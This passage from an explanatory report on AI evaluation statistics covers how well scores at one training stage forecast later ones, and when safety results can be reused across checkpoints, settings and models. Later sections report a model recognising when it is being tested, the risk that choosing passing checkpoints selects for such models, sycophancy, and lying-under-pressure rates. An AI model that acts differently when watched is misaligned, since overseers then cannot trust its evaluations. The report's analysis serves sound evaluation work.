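Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how similar results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 73 independent ones. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic drops from 44 to about 8 and is still significant, but the direct comparison drops from 3.5 standard errors to 1.5 and is no longer significant.

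This is a realistic size for the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports results from popular evaluations of Anthropic models in which the standard error more than triples after allowing for related questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) can allow for them by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas for fewer than a few hundred items, and shows that their intervals can also be inaccurate when questions come in clusters.

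When each case is a whole model, the sample is usually very small. With ten models, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.66 to be significant, and the true value has to be about 0.82 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with the same probability takes about 86 models. False alarms also become more common. According to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12% when they treat 11 to 20 models as the clusters. Ten checkpoints from a single training run are even weaker evidence than ten separate models, because they resemble one another. Passing the test is therefore rarely strong evidence for a chain of model scores, and evaluators should test individual prompts where they can.

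### What to do after a failure

A failed test shows that A still matters, but not why. As *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out, the same statistical test applies whether the controlled variable is a common cause of the other two or a step between them. A may affect C directly rather than through B, or A and C may share a cause that B doesn't record.

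Regulators once approved a drug for irregular heartbeats, like the one in the earlier question, based on the middle outcome, but later trials found that it significantly *increased* the risk of cardiac death, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes one way this can happen. A treatment may improve the middle outcome but also harm patients by another route, and if the harm grows in step with the improvement, the middle outcome may carry no information about survival.

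The safest response is to measure the relationship between the first and last stages directly instead of chaining results. The bank's auditor has already done most of this work, because the test required running early refusals through the app. The direct result of 50%, with a 95% range of about 43% to 57%, replaces the prediction of 62.5%.

If the company can't measure every future version directly, it can record more at B. In the 400-prompt example, the fine-tuned model reacted to alarming words and the app's filter reacted to grave harm. If the evaluators at B had recorded both features of each prompt, as well as whether the model refused, the result at A would have added no information within any of the four combinations of features. Half of the prompts refused at A involved grave harm, so the chain would have predicted 50%, which is correct. When nobody knows which features matter, the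 evaluators can save graded responses, reasons for refusal and the results of several attempts, or they can keep the result at A and predict the app's behaviour from A and B together.

Recording B in more detail also splits the prompts into more, smaller groups, which makes violations harder to detect. An evaluator who keeps trying different ways of recording B will eventually find one that passes, perhaps only because its groups are too small to reveal a violation. The new record therefore has to pass, with the same tolerance as before, on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

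## How well scores at one training stage predict the next

A company rarely has results from all three stages when it decides which version of a model to develop further. If it has five fine-tuned versions and can afford reinforcement learning for only one, it will usually pick the one with the highest score. In doing so, it assumes that the score is a sufficient summary of everything that came before it, which is the Markov condition again. Several research teams have tested this assumption by comparing many models before and after later training.

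### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then applied reinforcement learning to each. They varied the number and type of examples and the number of epochs (passes through the same data). They scored the models after each stage on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging 64 attempts.

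In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the fine-tuning score explained 43% of the variation in the final score (a correlation of 0.66). Without the Markov condition, a correlation of this size guarantees very little about a longer chain.

Reinforcement learning varies randomly from run to run, and no measurement could predict that variation, so the 43% doesn't prove that the score leaves out anything relevant. Comparing different ways of raising the score gives better evidence. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, more distinct examples, its scores after both stages rose. When they repeated the same examples, the fine-tuning score kept rising for up to four epochs, but the final score levelled off after two. A one-point gain in the fine-tuning score therefore led to a larger gain in the final score when it came from new data than when it came from repetition.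 This violates the Markov condition, because two models with the same fine-tuning score can have different expected final scores depending on how they reached it.

The prediction failed more badly for Qwen3-4B, where more epochs raised the fine-tuning score but lowered the final score. The team also fine-tuned this model on the shortest solutions, the longest solutions and mixtures of the two. All of these raised the fine-tuning score substantially, but only the longest solutions and one of the mixtures improved the final score. For Llama3-8B on a single benchmark, MATH-500, varied examples gave a fine-tuning score 5% lower than repeated examples did, but a final score almost 6% higher.

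### Two measurements that improved the forecast

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors in the same fine-tuned models. One was the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

Two models with the same average score of 25% can differ in how many problems they are able to solve. One might always solve a quarter of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem in a quarter of its attempts. Within 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves 25% of the problems and the second solves almost all of them. This matters because the reinforcement learning method in these experiments compares 16 attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones. A problem provides no training signal if all 16 attempts get the same score, as they always do for the first model. The second model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts on about 99%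 of problems.

Evaluators can estimate this measure by making more attempts than they need. If c of n attempts are right, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include at least one right answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A problem with 4 right answers in 256 attempts counts as 0.69 of a success within 64 attempts, although its average score is under 2%. The measure therefore picks up rare successes that the average nearly hides.

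The other predictor was the loss on held-out examples, which is lower when the model gives more probability to correct solutions it didn't train on. As Kang and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the same data, its benchmark score improved, but this loss eventually rose sharply, a sign that the model was fitting its training examples too closely. Models with a higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning.

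Both predictors ranked the models better than the fine-tuning score did. These are the rank correlations with the final score:

| What the team varied | Model | Fine-tuning score | Held-out loss | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
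| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The table has gaps because held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different datasets. Part of the difference in loss would come from how closely the held-out examples resemble each dataset.

The new measurements describe the same models at the same stage, so a better forecast means that the average score had left out information that helps with prediction, which the 43% could not show. In the Llama3-8B experiments on the choice of examples, success within 64 attempts had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 among models with similar training budgets, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for the fine-tuning score. This suggests that it reflects more than how much fine-tuning each model received. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the number of epochs still matters once both measurements are known, so their results don't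 establish that the fuller record satisfies the Markov condition.

The estimates are also less precise than the project's scale suggests, because each row of the table uses only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. When Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the ten Mistral models and predicted the other half, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation, with a reported error of 26 percentage points, and the fine-tuning score explained 29%, with a reported error of 38 points. They left Qwen3 out of these tables because its final scores were too close together. They also took the best result from at least four reinforcement learning runs for each model, so the forecasts are for a good run rather than a typical one.

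### From a base model to a coding agent

A developer choosing a base model has to predict further ahead, to how the model will perform after all the later training. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) paired ten public base models with the finished versions their developers released. They compared measurements of the base models with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported faults in real software projects.

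Running the final test on base models doesn't predict how their finished versions will rank. Five of the six base models tested on SWE-bench Verified solved no tasks, because base models struggle to operate the tools. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, but its finished version ranks only fourth among the six finished models.

Yu and colleagues therefore built probes from successful runs by much stronger agents. They replayed each run and tested the software after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The base model sees everything that the agent did before this step, and each probe then measures something different:

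- how much probability the base model gives to the decisive action
- whether it picks that action over three alternatives that fail the tests
- whether it can complete the task itself in at least one of several attempts

The table shows rank correlations between measurements of the base models and the finished models' scores on two tests. The probes use agent runs from DeepSWE, a separate set of tasks.

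| Measurement of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP (writing short functions) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the decisive action | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Choice of the decisive action | 0.87 | 0.80 |
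| Completing the task within 32 attempts | 0.95 | 0.93 |

All of these tests involve code, yet a buyer who ranked base models by HumanEval would have done worse than by guessing. The skill a test measures probably matters more than how close together its scores are. Fixing a fault in a project requires understanding how its files fit together, which RepoBench tests and HumanEval doesn't. Yu and colleagues suspect that the scores on the simplest tests are too close together. On MBPP, base models range from 67% to 86%, while their finished versions range from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. But RepoBench scores are even closer together, from 73% to 83%, and RepoBench predicts best of the ordinary tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

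Ten pairs leave a lot of uncertainty, and Yu and colleagues publish no error ranges. By the usual approximation, the 95% range for the correlation is about 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench and −0.83 to 0.33 for HumanEval, so HumanEval may be uninformative rather than misleading. The range for choosing the decisive action is 0.51 to 0.97, so this probe may be no better than RepoBench. The range for the probability of the decisive action is narrower, at 0.85 to 0.99. But the team compared different versions of its probes on the same ten pairs, which tends to make the best version look slightly better than it is. Scoring only the decisive step instead of every step, for example, raised the correlation from 0.92 to 0.96.

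Each finished model also went through a different developer's later training. This could strengthen the correlations rather than weaken them, because a developer with good data and skilled engineers may produce both a strong base model and strong later training. The base model's score would then partly reflect the developer's data and engineering skill.

Yu and colleagues' checks of APTBench, an earlier set of tests for base models, give some reason to take this seriously. They found in an audit that 43% of 1,682 APTBench coding questions did not have exactly one right answer, yet the average coding score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. One of the highest correlations, 0.99, came from a measure of word overlap on research tasks in Chinese. It is hard to see how that skill could determine whether a model fixes software, so the correlation probably arises because models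 that are better overall do better on both. They also calculated 21 such correlations with only ten models, so one of them could be very high partly by luck.

To separate the base model's effect from the developer's, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models identically. The fine-tuned models ranked in the same order on SWE-bench Verified as the public releases. The three probes also gave this order when the team built them from one set of agent runs, but they agreed less well when built from other sets. Three models have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match one time in six.

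### Recognising a good answer before being able to write one

Coding tests have a clear criterion for success, but much of an assistant's work is open-ended. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their finished versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades medical advice against detailed criteria.

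Li and colleagues instead tested 16 base models on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer met all the grading criteria, while the other was about as long but failed some of them. They scored each model by how often it gave the better answer a higher probability. These scores correlated above 0.90 with the finished models' results on HealthBench and on other open-ended tests of legal and financial work, following complex instructions, and writing.

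The models ranged from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and large models do better on most tests, which makes high correlations easier to get. But the same range of sizes also helps knowledge tests get high correlations, so size doesn't explain why the new method did better. A more likely reason is that Li and colleagues built the pairs from the questions and grading criteria of the final tests. A base model that can already distinguish answers that meet those criteria has less to learn. The method is therefore useful to a developer who knows what the finished model has to do, but less useful for behaviour that nobody has written criteria for.

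The team also trained three of the base models by reinforcement learning on HealthBench. The final order matched the forecast, with Qwen3-4B ahead of the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B, though three models is again a small sample.

### When checkpoints change places

Rankings can also change between checkpoints of a single model. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The team scored 23 checkpoints on 22 benchmarks, briefly fine-tuned each one, and scored the results on a different set of 13 benchmarks. It analysed the 13 earlier and 10 later checkpoints separately because it fine-tuned the earlier ones for two epochs and the later ones for one.

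The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for the earlier group and 0.44 for the later group. In the earlier group, the checkpoint from training step 210,000 rose from sixth place to first, and the one from step 159,000 fell from first to third.

That swap could easily be noise. The two checkpoints differed by 0.65 points before fine-tuning and 0.61 after, and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. Its published scores still give a rough idea of the random variation. The score after fine-tuning fell by 0.91 points between steps 96,000 and 102,000, then rose by 0.85 by step 108,000. Checkpoints this close together in training should be almost equally good, so a gap of 0.61 points is little evidence that one checkpoint is better than another.

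Noise doesn't explain the overall pattern, though, because random variation wouldn't sort the checkpoints by age. Ranking them by age alone, without their pretraining scores, gives a rank correlation of 0.96 with the scores after fine-tuning in both groups. From step 243,000 to step 345,000, the score before fine-tuning rose by only 0.6 points, while the score after fine-tuning rose by 2.4. The amount of training therefore still matters among checkpoints with similar pretraining scores, which again violates the Markov condition. A developer who stopped pretraining because the scores were flat would have stopped too early.

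The team used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of benchmarks rather than the change of stage. A checkpoint's age worked as a predictor only because all the checkpoints came from one run that kept improving, so it wouldn't help a developer choose between two runs.

*No Second Run* casts doubt on another common forecasting method, which predicts the results of a large training run from those of small ones. The paper points out that minor choices in fitting the trend can change the forecast, that small differences grow over trillions of fragments of text, and that the method assumes nothing changes except scale. In the project it describes, the team revised its data and settings before each new run. After training on a trillion fragments, the first pilot run averaged 47.8 on the benchmarks, the second 52.0 and the main run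 56.8, so a forecast from either pilot would have been several points too low. The team used the pilots to find faults and did not extrapolate their scores.

### What a sibling run can predict

The forecasts so far have concerned whole models, but a developer may also want to know which problems a model will get better at. Duan (2026) studied this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, using two base models of 1.5 billion parameters and 18 later training runs, mostly reinforcement learning by different groups. The analysis covers competition mathematics problems that the base model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts. The outcome is each problem's gain, which is the rise in its success rate after the later training.

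Duan first estimated how accurate any forecast could be. For each base model, Duan split the runs into two halves and checked whether their average gains agreed from problem to problem. The agreement implied a noise ceiling of about 0.9 for both base models. This ceiling is the highest correlation that a predictor can be expected to reach with the average gain, so most of the differences between problems in average gain were predictable in principle.

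The information available before training captured only a small part of the predictable variation in gains. The base model's own success rate on a problem correlated with the average gain at 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. The success rate of a larger model from the same family correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45. The share of the predictable variation that a signal captures is its squared correlation divided by the square of the ceiling. For the first base model, the ceiling on the problems used for this comparison was 0.95, so the larger model's success rate captured 0.27 / 0.90, or 30%.

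Duan got better forecasts from a sibling run, which is another group's finished training run on the same base model, than from the signals available before training. A single sibling's gains correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. A statistical model combining all the signals available before training reached 0.33 and 0.17. The sibling gave the better forecast for 17 of the 18 runs.

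Part of this advantage comes from how the gains are calculated. Every gain subtracts the base model's measured success rate, so if the base model was unlucky on a problem, all the runs appear to have improved on that problem. When Duan repeated the comparison with separate base-model samples for the sibling and the new run, the sibling's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. These were still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best single signal from the base model, but by a smaller margin than before.

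A sibling doesn't help predict the gains of a different base model. On problems that both base models could sometimes solve, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. Duan concludes that the gains depend on how a particular base model handles a problem, not on the problem alone. In supporting work that Duan cites, Yang and colleagues found problems with the same success rate before reinforcement learning but different rates after it. The differences appeared again in a second, independent set of answers, so chance in the final measurement is an unlikely explanation. Even for a single problem, the success rate before training is not enough to predict the rate after it.

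Final success rates were much easier to predict than gains. The signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final success rates, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains. A model that starts out better on a problem tends to stay better, so the starting level alone is a good predictor of the final level. Someone who wants to know what the later training will change needs a forecast of the gain instead.

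### What the successful forecasts share

The early measurements that predicted well mostly resembled the next stage. Checking whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts shows whether it produces successes that reinforcement learning can reinforce. Testing a base model on the decisive step of an agent's task places it in the middle of that task. Similarly, a short fine-tuning run shows how a checkpoint responds to further training. An average score on a convenient test has no such connection to the next stage.

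A developer can still use a plain score to discard the weakest versions. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the plain score's rank correlation with the final score was 0.69 to 0.78. The score is much less reliable for choosing among the best few, where a point gained through repetition can determine the order.

Most of these successes are also successes at ranking. Predicting a final score requires some complete runs, though perhaps not many, because the developer has to learn how the early measurement translates into final points. For Llama3-8B, Kang and colleagues averaged the forecasts from held-out loss and success within 64 attempts. This average explained 86% of the variation among the other 13 models when they fit the line with three complete runs, and 94% among the other 11 when they used five. The line applies to one base model and one reinforcement learning recipe, so a developer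 who changes either has to fit it again.

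## Reusing a safety result for a later checkpoint, setting or model

A developer who forecasts a benchmark score from an earlier stage usually checks the forecast by running the same benchmark on the finished model. With safety tests, developers sometimes test one version, release another without repeating the test, and treat the result as valid for both. The bank's auditor will find examples of this in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and its safety tests.

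Whether a safety result can be safely reused for an untested version depends on how that version is likely to differ from the tested one. A refusal rate can be reused if the later version refuses harmful requests at least as often, and a finding that a model can't do something dangerous can be reused if the later version is no more capable. Extra training that makes a model better at following instructions may leave the refusal rate unchanged but still undermine the finding about dangerous ability.

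### From a checkpoint to the released model

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", but doesn't describe what changed between that checkpoint and the release. The changes were probably small, but a reader has to trust that none of them affected refusals, honesty or dangerous skills.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi noted that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, often scored below its preview version in OpenAI's published results. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way. Roon said OpenAI hadn't updated the results because it now had to write system cards so often,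 and because it intended the tests to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

Tests on a weaker checkpoint can't rule out danger in a stronger model. As thezvi points out, a safety decision needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test of dangerous ability gives only a lower bound, because better prompting or tools might bring out more. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. OpenAI may still have been right about o1's risk level, but the published scores weren't good evidence for it. When thezvi asked the company which results applied to the released model, it gave no substantive answer in the two days before he published.

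The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. If the early version was not too good at AI research, it is safe to conclude that the released version isn't either.

Critics also apply one model's results to another. In the same post, thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not reach its threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. The argument may well be right, but it depends on the two models being similar, as a developer's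 argument would.

For refusals, a small re-test can replace the assumption that the earlier result still holds. If the released model refuses all of 300 harmful prompts drawn at random from the original test, its failure rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of what changed after the checkpoint was tested. This takes little time when a program does the grading. Re-testing is much more expensive when the original evidence came from weeks of work by human experts, so developers have the best reason to carry a result over in those cases.

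### From one setting to another

Companies also offer one model in several settings. The Pro version of GPT-5 uses parallel test-time compute, which usually means the model makes several attempts at once and the system combines them or picks one. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in this setting because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies".

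The two versions have the same weights, so this is a better argument than most. But extra attempts can change behaviour a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, independently each time. With eight attempts, at least one succeeds 57% of the time, so a system that can recognise the successful attempt is far more capable than the tested one. The effect on refusals depends on how the system chooses between attempts. If the model refuses a prompt in 95% of attempts, again independently, at least one of eight attempts will answer it 34% of the time. A system that follows the majority would almost always refuse, while one that picks the most helpful-looking attempt would answer about a third of the time.

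OpenAI has since narrowed the claim. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it "generally" treats the results as strong proxies for the Pro version, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. This division is sensible if OpenAI is right about which risks the setting affects.

Other settings that look minor can have large effects. xAI measured how often Grok 4 Fast lies under pressure, using a set of 1,000 questions. It got these rates from the same model:

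| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Without an added honesty instruction | 47% | 63% |
| With a few added sentences asking for honesty | 21% | 54% |

The deployed product had no such instruction, so the upper row applies to it. A bank that builds its own app on the model will write its own standing instructions, so any of the four figures may not apply to that app. The instruction's benefit doesn't carry over between modes either, since the instruction removes 26 points with reasoning on and only 9 with reasoning off.

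### A more capable model as an upper bound

A developer with a strong model and a weaker one may argue that if the strong one isn't dangerous, the weaker one can't be either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, makes this argument explicitly. Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. Since Sonnet 5 did worse on the automated tests, Anthropic says that the reasons for that decision "carry over directly" and that the Mythos 5 analysis "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". It therefore did not repeat the internal staff survey.

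The inference is valid if both comparisons concern the same ability. If Sonnet 5 is no better than Mythos 5 at the relevant work, and Mythos 5 is below the threshold, then Sonnet 5 is below it too. This holds because "no better than" is transitive, unlike most relations in a chained inference.

The difficulty is that the two links use different evidence. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5 because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. It used five automated tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code or writing a compiler, to place Sonnet 5 below Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer considers these tasks critical for the threshold, because recent models have passed the highest mark on nearly all of them. The chain therefore depends on the assumption that a model that is worse at these tasks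 is also worse at research in general. That is plausible here, since Mythos 5 did better on all five, mostly by a wide margin.

This conclusion would be less safe if the bound were a slightly weaker model. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 5 on four of the five tasks, so most people would call it the more capable model. But on the compiler task, Sonnet 5 passed 76.1% of the complex tests and Opus 4.7 only 70.4%. If compiler writing were the dangerous skill and 75% the limit, Opus 4.7 would be under the limit and Sonnet 5 over it. An upper bound on general ability limits a particular skill only if the stronger model is at least as good at that skill, which the evaluator has to measure.

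Anthropic reasoned more loosely about biological weapons. It judged Sonnet 5 "comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion that the model gives only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop new weapons. Because Sonnet 5 wasn't at the frontier, the company ran only automated tests, without expert testing or trials with human participants. Sonnet 5 did better than both Opus models in most conditions on a test of predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 45%, against 47% for Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with the two models being comparable, but they don't establish Opus 4.8 as an upper bound for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5, which Anthropic found superior overall, would have been the better reference.

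The bound can also be too low because the developer underestimated the stronger model. thezvi reports that METR attributed about 70% of o1's failures in its tests to causes that were probably spurious, such as using the tools incorrectly. Suppose a model passes 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If it would otherwise have passed all of those tasks, its true pass rate would be 82%. A weaker sibling that uses the tools correctly could then score above 40%, the supposed upper bound.

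An upper bound on a model's capability does not limit how badly it can behave. Sonnet 5 is less capable than recent Opus and Mythos models, but it was also less well aligned. Anthropic was right to run a separate alignment assessment for Sonnet 5 rather than rely on the capability comparison.

The ranking of models can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published less than three months later, shows that this mid-tier model matches or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test of cyber skills and is at or slightly above it in AI research ability. Anthropic therefore had no stronger model to use as a bound, and based its conclusion on internal measurements of the pace of development and on outside testing.

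Arguing from older models to newer ones is riskier still, because the newer model is usually more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that the current ones don't have severe hidden misalignment. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a long record of safe models would give little warning of the change.

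### Safety behaviour that changes between versions

A model's overall safety can stay about the same as its predecessor's while particular kinds of refusal get weaker, even if nobody set out to remove the safety training. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 5, on its standard safety evaluations. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. An auditor who reused Opus 5's surveillance result would have overestimated Opus 5.5's safety on that topic, even though "broadly comparable" was a fair summary overall.

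Refusals also trade off against helpfulness. In tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. On cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. A change meant to make a model more useful can therefore weaken its refusals even if the safety training stays the same.

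These comparisons are between whole releases, which differ in many ways, so they can't show which change caused a loss. To find out, a developer has to test the model separately on each type of harmful request, immediately before and after a single step such as fine-tuning on a customer's data or compressing the weights.

### When only the passing checkpoint is released

A safety result can be misleading even when the tested and released versions are identical, if the developer tested many checkpoints and released one because it passed.

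Suppose one training process produces safe models, which pass a safety test 95% of the time, and another produces unsafe models, which pass by luck 5% of the time. If the developer tests a single checkpoint chosen in advance and it passes, that result is 19 times as likely under the safe process as under the unsafe one. If the developer instead tests up to 20 checkpoints and releases the first to pass, the safe process will almost certainly produce a passing checkpoint, but the unsafe process will also produce one 64% of the time. An announcement that the released model passed is then only about 1.6 times as likely under the safe process as under the unsafe one.

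The developer can fix most of this problem by publishing the failures. Readers who learn that 19 checkpoints failed before one passed will conclude that the process is probably unsafe, but if the first checkpoint passed, they can give that result its full weight as evidence.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also inflates the result. If ten checkpoints all refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and each is tested on its own random sample of 200, the best will score about 93% on average by chance. If the developer tests that checkpoint again on new prompts, its expected score is 90%, so the second result is the one to report.

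The same effect can make estimates of dangerous abilities more cautious. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Sonnet 5 and reported the highest score on each test. This probably overestimates the model's ability, which is the safer error when the aim is to find an upper limit. The equivalent for refusals would be to report the lowest rate among the snapshots.

New prompts are not enough if the developer has trained the model on the kind of problem in the test. The model may have learned to behave well on prompts that look like the test, and it may also recognise that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but if these grew, a developer who kept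 the checkpoints that passed might be selecting for models that notice tests, and fresh prompts in the same style would not reveal this.

The best evidence comes from ordinary use and played no part in training or selection. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that included a score for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A good result on a similar test could therefore have been an artefact of that training. On that test, the main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o. In OpenAI's early trials with live traffic, sycophancy also fell, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The two measures are not identical, but their agreement is good evidence that the improvement was real.

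A model has live traffic only once some users have it, so before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had the new model write the last reply. This assumes that users would have had much the same conversations with the new model. To test the method, OpenAI also had the older model write its own last replies again and compared them with the originals. The rates of bad behaviour should have matched, but sometimes differed significantly. OpenAI calls the method experimental, and the published check lets readers judge how large the method's errors might be.

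### How small losses add up

Companies update their models repeatedly and usually ask whether each new version is about as safe as the last. Losses can accumulate even if each one stays within a two-point non-inferiority margin. If each update lowers the true refusal rate on harmful prompts by 1.5 points, ten updates lower it from 95% to 80%, and the model answers 20% of harmful prompts instead of 5%.

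Medical statisticians call this cumulative drift bio-creep. They know it from series of drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one that passed.

How quickly the refusal rate can fall across successive updates depends on the test each update must pass. Suppose the developer tests each version on 1,000 separate prompts, and an update lowers the true refusal rate from 95% to 93.5%. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the true loss is below two points. With this many prompts, the observed loss would have to be under about 0.3 points, so the update passes only 12% of the time. If the developer only checks that the decline isn't statistically significant, the update passes 70% of the time. This weaker check also gets easier to pass with fewer prompts, which rewards developers for testing less.

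China's medical device regulator uses a rule of the weaker kind, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that changes its algorithm normally has to submit the device for review again. One that only retrains the algorithm on new data has to do so if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Comparing against the registered version is a good choice because it stays fixed across minor updates, so their combined losses are counted. But with 200 cases for each version, an observed fall in accuracy from 95% to 91% would not be statistically significant, and the manufacturer could treat the update as minor.

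### Approval policies for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make planned changes without a new review if they had described the changes and a protocol for checking them in advance. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes the dilemma behind the proposal. Approving software that keeps learning may expose patients to risks that develop later, while locking it gives up much of the benefit of learning.

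The proposal did not specify what a protocol should require. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared six possible policies in simulations of software that diagnoses a disease. The simulations tracked the software's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by five points or more.

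Requiring each new version to improve on one measure does not prevent drift. In one simulation, the company kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step looks like a reasonable trade, but after two steps both measures are 1.25 points lower. The same drift could happen in AI development if one update gives up some legitimate help for stricter refusals and the next reverses the trade, with a small net loss each time.

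The table gives the sensitivity that each policy produced in three of the simulations. The first two columns show the version in use at the end, and the last shows the average over the whole period:

| Policy | Steady decline, at the end | Rises and falls, at the end | Growing data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
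| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limited number of errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limited ratio of errors | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the steady decline, comparing with the last version led to about nine approved updates and a loss of seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen steps and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing with the last version worked well there. Comparing with the first version led to 43 approvals and gave up much of the early improvement, because the first version was so poor that almost any other version beat it. Only the two policies that compared with every approved version did well in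 both simulations.

These two policies also limit how often chance leads to a bad approval, meaning approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. A company that proposes hundreds of updates will eventually get a bad one through by luck, even if each test has a false-approval rate of only 5%. The first policy therefore sets an error budget, which in the simulations was an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal uses part of the budget, and the company gets that part back when the proposal leaves the window. With one proposal per step and equal shares, each may have a false-approval rate of just over 1%. For each proposal, the policy compares the new version with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so it can make several comparisons without splitting the error rate further.

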